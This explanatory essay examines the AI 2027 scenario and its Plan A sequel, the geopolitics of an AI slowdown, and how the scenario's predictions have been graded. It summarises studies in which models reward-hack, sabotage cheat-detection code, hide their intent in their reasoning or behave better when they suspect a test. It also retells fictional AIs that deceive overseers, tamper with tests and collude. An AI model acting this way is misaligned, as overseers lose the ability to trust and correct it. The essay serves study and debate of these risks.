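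The researchers gather the decisive evidence only after the committee votes to slow down, because they need the slowdown to gather it. If the committee had insisted on proof before slowing down, it would never have had any.

OpenBrain then goes through four models:

- **Safer-1** is still misaligned, since its training resembles Agent-4's, but it reasons in English that people can read. Any serious plotting would soon come to light.
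- **Safer-2** is aligned. The researchers train many models, compare each one's thoughts with the specification, and change the training until the two match.
- **Safer-3** is harder to read. The researchers trust it because of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe.
- **Safer-4** is a superintelligence. AI systems have written most of its safety case and tests, and some of the staff beg for more time.

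The ending is therefore ambiguous again. If Safer-4 were misaligned, nobody would find out until it was too late, and the story turns out well because the earlier work happened to be good enough. China's developers are less fortunate. American diplomats warn them that their model, DeepCent-2, is probably misaligned, but it passes the tests they run. The Americans then ask how long DeepCent-2 has been in charge of security at the datacentres where the tests took place, implying that it could have tampered with them.

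Alexander's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, on Astral Codex Ten, treats readable reasoning as pivotal. In the race ending, the AI systems think and communicate in "neuralese", long lists of numbers that pass directly from one step of the model's processing to the next. In the slowdown ending, the company accepts weaker performance and keeps its AIs using English. Alexander hopes that real researchers who are considering neuralese will remember it as the decision that doomed humanity in the story.

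Companies have a considerable incentive to use neuralese, which Kokotajlo and colleagues estimate could carry more than 1,000 times as much information as text. A model that chooses each word or word fragment from a vocabulary of 100,000 passes on only about 17 bits at a time. As far as they knew in April 2025, no leading company used neuralese in its best models, because it made training less efficient. They expected that to change by April 2027. They say that if the first AI systems to automate AI research still think in mostly faithful English, misalignment will be much easier to notice and their whole story should be more optimistic.

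### How the assumptions compare with recent experiments

Some experimental evidence now supports the claim that training for success can damage a model's wider character. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) gave a model documents about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real tasks from Anthropic's training programme where such cheating was possible. The model learned to cheat, and at about the same time it began to misbehave in ways the researchers had never rewarded. When they asked it to work on code for detecting cheating, it tried to sabotage the code in 12% of cases.

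Ordinary safety training then made the model behave well in conversations, but it continued to misbehave when it worked as an agent. Kokotajlo and colleagues describe something similar, including a fix that removes the symptoms only where people check for them. However, the researchers had supplied the ideas for cheating and chosen tasks that allowed it. When they told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting, it still cheated, but most of the other misbehaviour did not appear. This suggests that whether cheating leads to other misbehaviour depends on how a model interprets what it is rewarded for, which developers can influence.

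Reading a model's reasoning can make its cheating easier to detect, as long as training hasn't taught the model to hide its intent. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) studied an OpenAI model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks. A weaker model, GPT-4o, caught 60% of cases when it saw only the model's actions and 95% when it could also read the model's reasoning. Kokotajlo and colleagues cite the paper in their appendix because the model had sometimes written openly that it was going to hack the task.

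The researchers then penalised the model for reasoning that revealed an intention to cheat. After enough of this training, it still cheated but no longer mentioned it in its reasoning. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain avoids this problem by not training Safer-1's thoughts to look nice. A company can therefore lose the ability to read a model's intentions in its reasoning, even without adopting neuralese, if it rewards or penalises what that reasoning says.

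Even a large improvement in test results can be hard to interpret. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) taught OpenAI's o3 model to reason about a set of rules against deception before acting. In tests unlike those used in training, the share of cases in which it secretly broke rules or withheld information fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the trained model also remarked more often that it might be in a test, and further experiments showed that this awareness itself reduced misbehaviour. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear when the model believes the situation is real. OpenBrain has the same difficulty interpreting the improvement when Agent-3 fabricates less often.

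Both endings of *AI 2027* also assume that AI will do much of the research needed to align its successors. Anthropic (2026) tested a small version of this in *Automated Alignment Researchers*. The task was to train a strong model using only a weaker model's judgements, much as OpenBrain has Agent-3 grade Agent-4. Two human researchers spent a week on it and recovered 23% of the performance the strong model would have reached with correct answers. Nine AI agents then worked on it for five more days and recovered 97%.

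That is a striking result for a problem whose solution a computer can score, but it is less reassuring about the rest of alignment research. The best method brought no statistically significant improvement when Anthropic tried it on one of its larger models with its regular training setup. Some of the agents also found ways to raise their scores without solving the problem, which people noticed because they could still follow what the agents had done. OpenBrain's staff lose that ability with Agent-4, and again with Safer-4 in the slowdown ending.

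## What scenarios assume about governments, rivals and the public

In *AI 2027*, a committee of ten company leaders and officials decides whether OpenBrain keeps using Agent-4. The White House sets up the committee in October 2027, after a whistleblower leaks the safety team's memo to the New York Times. The White House also considers replacing OpenBrain's chief executive with someone it trusts, but backs off when employees protest.

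In Kokotajlo and colleagues' story, very few people know enough to object until the leak. The only people who know everything Agent-2 can do are the team working on it, OpenBrain's leaders and security staff, a few dozen American officials, and Chinese spies. OpenBrain later sidelines or dismisses employees who sympathise with AI safety, for fear they will talk. It had promised to show its models to the British government's AI evaluators before deploying them, but it takes "deploying" to mean releasing to the public, so the British learn nothing about models it keeps for itself.

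### The vote on Agent-4

The worried researchers tell the committee that years of progress are happening in weeks and that the whole project depends on an AI that may be working against it. Other researchers and executives repeat the company's earlier objections that the evidence is weak and that DeepCent is close behind. They add that a slowdown would give up the American lead unless the government sabotaged the Chinese project, probably with military strikes, or negotiated a last-minute treaty. The chief executive pretends to be neutral and suggests a compromise in which Agent-4 gets more safety training and closer monitoring while research continues at almost full speed.

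The leak pushes the committee towards stopping. Congress issues subpoenas, and 20% of Americans name AI as the country's most important problem. OpenBrain was already unpopular. In July, 60% of Americans disapproved of it and 25% approved, but the White House responded with job training and unemployment insurance and kept racing. With the memo public, people who disliked AI for different reasons have a specific decision to oppose.

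Fear of DeepCent, however, weighs against a pause, even though China joins European leaders in publicly demanding one. Chinese diplomats had already raised the idea of an arms control treaty in August, but the Americans showed no interest. The committee is therefore weighing the danger of losing to China without having found out whether China would stop too.

In both endings of "AI 2027", the committee members have the same evidence when they vote on whether to slow down. The scenario attributes the vote to slow down to public pressure and the members' own fears, but both are also present in the race ending, where the committee votes to continue. Kokotajlo and colleagues found the race ending more plausible, so the narrow margin of the vote doesn't mean they thought the two endings were about equally likely.

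The slowdown is also brief. In December 2027, American and Chinese diplomats discuss doing nothing, going to war, pausing AI development, merging their research or creating an international regulator. They end up doing nothing, because each government doubts the other's honesty and doesn't want to be seen giving in. In February 2028, the President chooses to race for a decisive advantage over China.

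Peace comes that July, when DeepCent-2 secretly contacts Safer-4 and offers to betray China in return for a share of the resources in space. The two AIs write a public treaty and design a joint successor, Consensus-1, to enforce both the treaty and their private bargain. Safer-4 reports all of this to the White House, while DeepCent-2 lies to Beijing. Governments in both endings accept a treaty that AI systems have designed, so the result depends on whether at least one of those systems is aligned, and in the race ending neither is.

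### Leads, stolen models and computing power

The case against slowing down depends on how close China is and how quickly it could catch up. Kokotajlo and colleagues give these figures, the last two rows coming from the slowdown ending:

| Date in the story | DeepCent's position | Share of the world's AI computing power |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2026 | About 6 months behind | China 12% |
| August 2027 | 2 months behind | OpenBrain 20%, China 10% |
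| December 2027 | Level with OpenBrain | OpenBrain 50%, China 10% |
| February 2028 | Slightly behind | OpenBrain 50%, China 10% |

Agent-4 speeds up algorithmic progress 50-fold, so two months bring more than eight years' worth. OpenBrain could have investigated Agent-4 for several months and still been ahead if it had led by a year. With a lead of only a week, it would have been overtaken by DeepCent almost as soon as it paused to investigate, unless both paused together.

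The theft of Agent-2 is one reason the lead is so short. In the story, thieves use an insider's credentials to copy the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI. They copy about 4% of the model from each of about 25 servers at once and finish in less than two hours. Without the theft, DeepCent would probably have been further behind in October, and the committee would have had more time. Even with the weights, DeepCent progresses at only half OpenBrain's pace, mainly because it has fewer chips.

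Theft matters less if companies publish good models. The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* that open models would fade. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) rates this prediction as the essay's clearest miss and says the error weakens the essay's geopolitical argument. Security cannot stop a rival from legally downloading an open model. Stealing would still be worthwhile if companies kept much better models for their own use, as OpenBrain does.

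Concentrating American computing power lets OpenBrain slow down without losing the race to China. Switching to safer models erases OpenBrain's lead by December. But the President has forced the sale of its American rivals' computing power under the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry. OpenBrain then has five times as much computing power as China and gradually pulls ahead again. If China had had as much as OpenBrain, OpenBrain would probably have lost the race after switching to safer models.

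As China's leaders see America's lead growing, they want a mutual slowdown and consider going to war if they can't get one. They have been preparing to invade Taiwan, which makes most of America's AI chips. More American chips would make it easier for OpenBrain to be careful, but they would also give China more reason to attack before it was too late.

The government could have taken control of OpenBrain much earlier. In February 2027, the President considers nationalising the company, but his advisers from the technology industry talk him out of it. Outside the scenario, *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) notes that a commission advising Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" for AGI in 2024. A government project might have prevented the theft of Agent-2 and ended the race between American companies. But its tighter secrecy would have made a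 leak less likely, and without the leak, the committee would have been under much less pressure to slow down.

### AI 2040: Plan A

In *AI 2040*, Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (July 2026) recommend a course for governments, called Plan A, in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. They say the plan is plausible enough to aim for, but they do not predict that it will happen.

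Scott Alexander, who wrote a small part of Plan A, explains its premise in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The American government makes only good decisions, and every other country behaves realistically, which includes cheating when it would benefit. The story can therefore be used to test whether the plan would work if an American president adopted it, but it provides no evidence that one would.

Several "Mythos moments", named after Anthropic's Claude Mythos, persuade the American government to act. In each, a new model's abilities alarm officials. Voters also worry about their jobs, and both presidential candidates try out increasingly drastic ideas. The government concludes that it can't control AI while the race continues, but its analysts warn that slowing down alone would let China overtake it. The president then proposes that the two countries regulate AI jointly. China agrees because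 it has similar fears and, since it is losing the race, would gain from an enforced tie.

#### Limits and inspections

A blogger's *Executive summary* of Plan A lists its first steps. Each country declares its computing power, the world pauses the training of new models, and a long negotiation follows. Training then resumes under "Total Research Transparency", which requires the leading companies to publish their algorithms and give others access to their models.

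Companies continue to build and sell AI, but only up to a capability limit that both countries raise at the same time. The countries also restrict AI-driven industrial growth to special economic zones that both can monitor. Otherwise, one economy could grow so much faster than the other that the weaker country would feel threatened again.

To check compliance, the two governments need to know where the chips are. Alexander describes three measures:

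- They jointly control the supply of new AI chips, which only a few companies can design and only a few factories can make.
- They find existing chips by looking for large datacentres and following sales records. AI Futures Project estimates that this would locate 98.5% of them.
- They move the chips to licensed datacentres, where each country's inspectors can install monitoring equipment and check that nobody has tampered with it. The equipment would take another one or two years to develop.

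For enforcement, each side can destroy the other's computing power, but it would lose its own in return. The plan's name for this is "mutually assured compute destruction", after the nuclear doctrine.

#### Why superintelligence waits until 2040

The two countries raise the ceiling on AI capability quickly in the early 2030s, then hold it at roughly the level of the most brilliant humans in the mid-2030s. Alexander writes that people could still confine a misaligned AI at that level to a secure datacentre. Vast numbers of these systems work on alignment under close supervision. Around 2040, once people are very confident that the systems are aligned, the systems take control of the most dangerous decisions, such as the use of nuclear weapons, and superintelligence follows soon after.

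Alexander gives three main reasons for not waiting much longer. First, arms control agreements tend to collapse. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, collapsed when the two countries fell out over Ukraine. Second, someone might use the missing 1.5% of chips to build a dangerous AI in secret, which AI Futures Project thinks would take more than ten years. Third, as chips and algorithms improve, small groups will eventually be able to train dangerous AI on equipment nobody can track.

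Even with the delay, society would have little time to adjust. In Plan A, the economy roughly doubles every year, and only 8% of Americans have paid work by the mid-2030s, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a podcast summary by Luisa Rodriguez and Elizabeth Cox.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a proposal from MIRI, is stricter. It would also have the United States and China lead a coalition and track chips, but it would restrict dangerous research as well as large training runs until AI development could proceed safely, with no target year. This avoids trusting AI systems as clever as the best humans to do alignment research. But a ban without an end date has to last longer, which is a serious weakness if Alexander is right about how treaties fail.

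### Objections to Plan A

In a comment on Kokotajlo and colleagues' announcement, a reader named Tóth Csaba says the plan leaves its political assumptions unstated. It requires leaders to believe by about 2028 that a race to superintelligence is under way and that AI policy is inseparable from policy towards China. He thinks most politicians regard AI and China as separate subjects. He also asks why a government that feared superintelligence would leave it with private companies, when a promise to take them over would be simpler and probably more popular.

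Alexander replies to the first point that the plan deliberately assumes wise American leaders, and that a crisis may make politicians adopt whichever workable plan is ready. That is a reasonable defence of writing the plan, but it doesn't make wise leaders more likely. Csaba's second point is harder to answer, because the President in *AI 2027* does take partial control of the companies. A treaty might still be possible under public ownership, but the negotiations and the balance of power within each country would be very different.

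*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a forum post, objects that the plan is only half a deal because it explains in detail how each government would see and threaten the other's computing power, but not how the two would make decisions together. If America wants to raise the ceiling in 2034 and China thinks the existing models are already too dangerous, the plan needs some way to settle the disagreement other than a threat to destroy the chips.

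*Total research transparency would be nice*, another forum post, presents transparency as the main way the countries would decide on rules. Having the same evidence about each model should remove some disagreements, but it would not remove those over how much risk to accept. In *AI 2027*, the committee members split 6–4 after hearing the same briefing.

The third objection is that a country could cheat by running a secret project. AI Futures Project gives such a project less than a 10% chance of both staying hidden and progressing fast enough to win, so a country should not think it worth trying. A reader replied that China would gain from the deal even if its secret project failed, because the deal would slow America down. This is true, but China starts behind and would also have to slow down, and a country caught cheating could lose its computing power.

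The 98.5% estimate matters more, because the speed of a secret project would depend on how many chips inspectors missed. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo et al.) assumes that a hidden cluster with 5% of the former computing power would do research about 5% as fast. By the same rule, a country that hid 1.5% of its chips would need ten years to do the research that all of its chips could do in about eight weeks. If inspectors missed 10%, the same research would take about a year and a half. A secret project could also use the algorithms that everyone else had published, so the transparency that makes the deal easier to check would help cheaters too.

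### How events in 2026 compare

In *AI 2027*, other companies are three to nine months behind OpenBrain, but by early 2026 several real American companies were competing for the lead. Steven Veld's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) therefore gives OpenBrain two American rivals that are only a month behind. A vote inside one company to slow down would achieve much less there, because its competitors could overtake it within weeks without stealing anything. A government could order all of them to slow down at once, but China would remain a problem.

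Leaders of real AI companies have also been more willing to ask for restraint than OpenBrain's leaders are. In September 2026, Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported that AI executives and researchers increasingly believed they could not safely slow down on their own and wanted governments, rivals or outside institutions to restrain everyone. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that racing ahead "at all costs seems absurd" once a person takes the stakes seriously. OpenBrain's leaders also believe that stopping alone would achieve little, but they treat this as a reason to continue.

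The United States and China began talking about AI earlier than they do in *AI 2027*. After President Trump met President Xi in September 2026, the United States announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* reported that China gave the dialogue a more modest name, the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The two sides planned another exchange by November.

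The channel could be useful if a company discovered something like Agent-4, because its government could warn the other quickly, but the other government might not believe the warning. In the slowdown ending, American diplomats offer to prove that DeepCent-2 is misaligned if China gives them its weights, and Chinese leaders suspect a trick. Plan A's proposed solution is inspections and shared research, which require far more trust and preparation than a channel for messages. The talks make a deal somewhat more plausible than *AI 2027* suggested, but agreeing to talk is the easiest step towards one.

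### The argument that AI is a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, reject the idea that a single decision will determine how AI turns out. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that AI will change the world as electricity did, profoundly but over decades. A new method has to become a useful product, and then people and organisations have to change how they work. Factories gained little from electric motors until owners had spent decades redesigning buildings and production lines around them.

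Narayanan and Kapoor think much of the restraint on AI comes from ordinary institutions. A hospital that wants to let an AI prescribe drugs has to consider regulators, insurers, lawsuits and its own doctors, and it can begin with a small trial. Regulators, insurers and doctors can each refuse or delay a particular use without believing in superintelligence or reaching an agreement with China, and a failure in one place can teach others to be more careful. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore favour making society more resilient, and they worry that restricting AI to a few trusted organisations would concentrate power and create single points of failure.

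This is a strong objection to the later chapters of *AI 2027*, in which governments hand over military planning and whole industries to AI within months. It is weaker against the chapters before the vote, because Agent-4 becomes dangerous inside OpenBrain, which can adopt its own model without waiting for hospitals or insurers. METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled suggests that AI can speed up AI research while most of the economy is still learning to use it.

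Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that greater intelligence would give an AI that much power, since acting in the world takes money, access and other people's cooperation. Kokotajlo and colleagues expect a sufficiently capable AI to obtain all three by being useful and appearing trustworthy. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, people should see many limited failures and have years to respond to them. In *AI 2027*, the warning consists of a memo and a month of public anger, and the people who could stop Agent-4 have one vote on whether to do so.

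## How to judge a scenario and how AI 2027 has fared

Readers of *AI 2027* can picture the leaked memo and the 6–4 vote, and may think both are more likely than they did before reading it. Research on judgement suggests that they should distrust this impression.

### Why detail makes a story more convincing

Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, described a woman named Linda, who is 31, bright and outspoken, and who cared deeply about discrimination as a student. They asked 142 students whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. 85% of the students chose the second answer, which can't be more probable because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Psychologists call this error the conjunction fallacy.

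Professional forecasters make the same mistake. At a conference in 1982, Tversky and Kahneman asked one group of them how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to suspend diplomatic relations the next year. The average answer was 0.14%. Another group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* the two countries would suspend relations, and their average was 0.47%. The invasion supplied a reason for the break, which made it easier to imagine.

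*AI 2027* gives reasons of this kind throughout. For example, China's theft of Agent-2 makes it easier to believe that OpenBrain would refuse to pause, but the theft and the refusal happening together is less likely than the refusal happening with or without the theft.

In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the political psychologist Philip Tetlock reports a related problem. He asked experts to work through scenarios, including ones in which Canada broke up, and imagining how each outcome could happen made them think it more likely. This happened even with mutually exclusive outcomes, so the experts' probabilities added up to more than 100%. Experts who drew on many different ideas were the most susceptible, although they were otherwise the better forecasters. Someone who reads both endings of *AI 2027* and then a scenario in which progress stalls could easily come to think all three more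 likely, although at most one can happen.

Multiplying the probabilities of a scenario's steps is a useful check on how likely the whole story is. Even if each step has an 80% chance, given the steps before it, a story of four steps has only a 41% chance and a story of ten has 11%. *AI 2027* has far more than ten steps.

### What an improbable story is good for

A low probability for the whole story is no reason to discard it, since any equally detailed alternative would also be improbable. A comment on *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), a forum post that grades the scenario, illustrates this with a computer that draws a picture in which each dot independently has a 51% chance of being black and a 49% chance of being white. The most likely picture is completely black, but nearly every picture the computer draws will be about half white. The commenter suggests asking about a summary of the picture,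 such as how many dots are white. For AI, the equivalent might be how many major breakthroughs happen by a certain date.

It is more useful to ask whether the events in *AI 2027* are happening in roughly the right order and at roughly the right speed than to ask whether the scenario will come true exactly as written.

Writing a story out can also expose contradictions in its writers' beliefs. Kokotajlo and colleagues found one when they tried to write an ending in which researchers had much longer to solve alignment, but couldn't make the international politics realistic. Someone who says only that governments will "probably slow things down if necessary" would not run into this problem.

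Detail also gives critics something to check. A forecast of a 65% score on a named test by mid-2025 is easier to prove right or wrong than a claim that "AI agents will improve quickly." Astral Codex Ten hoped that the scenario would at least get people to explain specifically where they disagreed.

### How the pace score works

The AI Futures Project compares AI 2027 with real events using a pace score, the speed of actual progress divided by the speed the scenario predicted. A score of 1 means events are on schedule. If something takes ten months in reality and six in the scenario, the score is 0.6.

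In February 2026, AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) put the overall score at about 0.65. To turn this into a new date for takeoff, count from April 2025, when the scenario came out:

- The story's takeoff begins in January 2027, 21 months after publication. At 65% of the pace, 21 months become about 32, which gives December 2027.
- It ends in December 2027, about 33 months after publication. These become about 51 months, which gives the middle of 2029.

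The takeoff therefore starts nearly a year late and lasts about 18 months instead of 12. The graders thought even this was somewhat early, because they expected companies' computing power and research staff to grow more slowly in future, so they moved the takeoff to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

The calculation assumes that reality follows the same path as the story, only faster or slower. The graders recognise this and say one should first check whether things are "veering off in a different direction entirely". A pace score can't show this, because if AI became excellent at coding and then stopped improving, the score might be close to 1 until the month progress stopped.

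### The grades for 2025

The February grading covers events up to the end of 2025. These were the main numerical results:

| Measure | Prediction in *AI 2027* | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems | 85% by mid-2025, up from 72% | 74.5% | Far behind |
| Time horizon at 80% success | A path leading to a superhuman coder in March 2027 | Growth 1.04 times as fast as on that path | On pace |
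| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion (OpenAI) | Slightly ahead |
| Leading company's valuation | $500 billion in June 2025 | $500 billion in October 2025 (OpenAI) | Behind |
| Speed-up of AI research from AI | Rising from its level in early 2025 | At the end of 2025, about where the story had started | Behind |
| Computing power | Rapid growth | Similar growth, except perhaps in the largest training run | Mostly on pace |

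The time horizon score depends on which curve is used. The scenario's website also showed a steeper curve, which the forecasters had drawn by mistake, and against that curve the score is 0.66 instead of 1.04.

The low grade for research speed-up came mainly from the forecasters later deciding that they had overestimated how much AI was helping in early 2025. They wrote the story before METR published a trial in which experienced programmers worked more slowly with AI tools than without them. In a reply to a reader, AI Futures Project says that AI's contribution did grow a good deal during 2025, so the grade is arguably too harsh. The forecast still counts as a miss, because a story that starts from too high a level will reach later levels too early.

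The graders thought most of the story's descriptive claims were on pace. In the story, companies advertise agents as personal assistants, but few people use them. OpenAI launched such an agent in July 2025 with an animation of it booking a trip. Coding agents in the story also change programmers' work, with little public attention. By September 2025, Anthropic's Claude Code was earning money at a rate of more than $500 million a year. The story's programmers give these agents instructions through Slack or Teams. Real programmers did not often do this, but the graders thought the prediction was right in spirit.

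The story did worse on competition and secrecy. It put OpenBrain three to nine months ahead of its rivals, whereas the graders estimated the real leader's advantage at two months at most. A reader added, and one of the graders agreed, that customers were getting the best coding agents only about a month after the companies' own staff. Both errors matter for warnings, because the public's ignorance in *AI 2027* depends partly on that lead. The delay before release may have grown since then, as Anthropic had three unreleased models when METR assessed it in autumn 2026.

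The prediction that AI systems in public use would no longer behave as outrageously as Sydney was also doubtful. In July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began calling itself "MechaHitler". The graders call this a potential counterexample. The prediction covered only unprovoked behaviour, and users had provoked some of Grok's.

### What changed during 2026

By April, AI agents were improving at coding faster than the forecasters had expected. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median date for an Automated Coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. One reason was that, after being very impressed by Claude Opus 4.6, he lowered the 80% time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one.

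In August, AI Futures Project raised the overall pace score to between 0.7 and 0.9, depending on which measures it included and how it averaged them. At 0.75, an Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027. Kokotajlo also considered a pace of 0.6, which would delay the arrival to early 2028. He gave the method little weight and moved his final forecast only one month earlier because of it.

The August score isn't directly comparable with February's because the graders had since dropped their predictions for benchmarks in mid-2025 and for computing power in late 2025, which were now old. That removed the bad miss on SWE-bench Verified and several predictions about computing power that had mostly gone well. Some of the apparent acceleration may therefore come from this change.

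The graders thought the chapter for early 2026, titled "Coding Automation", was very accurate. They thought the next one, in which China's government brings the country's AI research together around DeepCent, was less accurate. They aren't experts on China, but they thought they would probably have heard if this had happened. The story's figures on China were more accurate than its plot. It put DeepCent six months behind, and the real gap was about seven months. It gave China 12% of the world's AI computing power, which still seemed reasonable to the graders.

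In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain also protects itself against organised criminals and disgruntled employees by this point. The graders doubted that Anthropic and OpenAI deserved the same rating as OpenBrain, because neither company was yet secure against its own AI agents.

In November 2026, METR found that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled, mostly because of AI. Lifland and colleagues concluded that AI's speedup of its own development was about five months ahead of the story, which doesn't reach that level until April 2027.

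### How events can be behind and ahead at once

The August and November results cannot both describe progress along a single timeline. In mid-August, 16 months after publication, a pace of 0.8 would put the real world about 13 months into the story. On 10 November, 19 months after publication, being five months ahead would put it 24 months in. The real world would have had to advance 11 months through the story in less than three months.

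The two results differ mainly because the August score averages several measures, including public concern about AI, while the November result covers only one. That measure had looked bad in February, when the forecasters had to estimate it from a few surveys and experiments. METR then saw records from inside a leading company. Anthropic's progress had started to speed up about a year earlier, so some of what looked like a sudden jump had already happened without outsiders being able to see it.

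The five-month figure is also uncertain. The story's multipliers apply only to algorithmic progress, while the new estimate applies to all AI progress, so comparing them requires a conversion. METR puts the total speed-up between 1.3 and 3, so Anthropic could be behind the story or further ahead of it. Readers also can't check most of the evidence, because Anthropic removed it. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who complained that METR's report "is missing too much".

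AI may be much less useful in ordinary research than *AI 2027* projected for this point. Naam calculates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes inside Google and, after an adjustment for unclear or impossible tasks, about 16 minutes inside OpenAI. The original *AI 2027* chart implied tasks lasting months by now, a gap he puts at more than a hundredfold.

The mistake in that chart doesn't explain the gap. The central path of the forecasters' own model reaches about three working weeks, or 120 hours, at the end of 2026, 450 times as long as 16 minutes. Some of the difference comes from how people measure tasks. METR times skilled programmers who are new to the work, and specialists who know it well might be up to ten times as fast. Dividing by ten to allow for this still leaves a 45-fold gap.

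*AI 2027* made its prediction about tasks like METR's, so Naam's figures don't show that the prediction was wrong. They challenge the assumption that made it interesting, that an AI able to finish three-week test tasks could do something close to three weeks of a researcher's work. If Naam is right, METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic becomes harder to explain, unless AI can help a great deal by doing many short tasks, as it may be doing for researchers who try ten of Claude's ideas at once.

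In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the newsletter writer Zvi thinks the forecasters were right to shorten their timelines in November but worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome. He puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He also wonders why anyone needed METR to confirm what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying for months.

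### Who chooses the measures

*AI 2027* was scored by its own writers, who chose the measures, estimated several of the real values and decided how to combine them. They have been fairly open, publishing a spreadsheet and a list of misses, and they were hard on themselves over research speed-up, but their choices still affect the result considerably.

The February figure of 0.65 comes from grouping the predictions into categories and averaging the categories, which gives between 0.58 and 0.66. If every prediction counts equally, the average is 0.75 and the median is 0.84. The graders preferred categories because 7 of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, which they consider less informative about AI's abilities. Their reason is sensible, and the result is less favorable to the scenario. The takeoff would begin in May 2027 at 0.84 and in April 2028 at 0.58, so the choice of averaging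 method can shift the date by nearly a year.

Some of the predictions have no single value to compare with reality. The story gives no time horizon for the end of 2026, so the graders infer one from their models. The original timelines model gives about three working weeks, while a path they fitted by hand in the newer model gives about a year, roughly 17 times as long.

Vague wording is another difficulty. The scenario said that companies would "frequently" update their models, and the graders counted this as correct because releases had become more common. One reader had taken it to mean daily or weekly training on new information, and gave the prediction a B or B minus. (The grader replied that the story doesn't describe continual training of that sort until early 2027.)

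Another reader objected to the grade for biological weapons. The graders wrote that AI's abilities seemed on track because OpenAI and Anthropic had both raised their official risk levels. But Anthropic had said only that it could not rule out the need for stronger safeguards, and OpenAI had said only that it expected future models to reach the higher level. Neither precaution showed that an AI could get a beginner through the laboratory work. The objection is a good one, because *AI 2027* predicted "substantial help" to terrorists, and a company's precautions are at best indirect evidence of that.

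AI 2027's claims about alignment may be impossible to grade in advance. A comment on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* notes that nobody can grade the claim "the model was aligned" until something goes badly wrong. A real company in the same position as OpenBrain with Agent-3 would look exactly like a company whose alignment training had worked, and both would fit the scenario.

### Outside gradings

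*Checking in on AI-2027* judged the predictions for August 2025 much more favourably. It found that nearly all of them had come true by the end of September, so the story was late "by weeks, not months". The difference is partly due to the choice of score on SWE-bench Verified. *Checking in on AI-2027* used Claude Sonnet 4.5's score of 82%, which Anthropic obtained by letting the model make many attempts and choosing the best. AI Futures Project used 74.5%, the best result by August without this method.

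| | Expected gain | Actual gain | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without repeated attempts, to August 2025 | 13 points | 2.5 points | About 0.2 |
| With repeated attempts, to the end of September 2025 | 15 points in 5 months | 12 points in 6 months | About 0.67 |

The second row follows the calculation of a critic who replied to the post. He also pointed out that the post had used a revised version of OSWorld, the test of basic computer tasks, instead of the version the scenario named. The revision raised one model's score from 28% to 36% but lowered another's from 38% to 31%, so it's hard to know which way this biases the comparison.

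A delay of weeks also matters more than it seems when the forecast is only a few months old. The post's writer later calculated, in reply to another critic, that something that takes five months instead of four is happening at 80% of the expected speed, and that at that speed the events of January 2027 would arrive around June. The critic added that even someone who thought *AI 2027* absurd would probably have predicted the summer of 2025 almost as accurately.

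### The 2021 essay

People often cite Kokotajlo's earlier scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, as a reason to take *AI 2027* seriously. The earlier scenario's general picture of the years since its publication was remarkably accurate.

Its timing errors were the opposite of those *AI 2027* made for 2025, because events came sooner than it predicted. The American chip controls came after about 15 months instead of 34, more than twice as fast as predicted, and AI mastered Diplomacy nearly three times as fast as predicted. These two records don't point to a consistent bias that readers could easily correct for.

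The record is some evidence of Kokotajlo's judgement, but it is weaker than it looks. Many other people were also making predictions in 2021, and people remember his essay because it turned out well. The essay was also an easier test, because it described AI improving through ordinary human effort and stopped before AI started to do the research, the stage where *AI 2027* is most contentious. Kokotajlo considers *AI 2027* the more speculative of the two.

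### What forecasters expected of 2025

The 2025 survey run by AI Digest, a group that explains AI progress to the public, gives a rough idea of how hard that year was to predict. Epoch AI, which analysed the answers together with AI Digest and AI Futures Project, reports the median forecasts of 421 people for the end of the year:

| Question | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research engineering; 1 is the level of human experts) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
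| SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's most important problem | 2% | About 0.6% |

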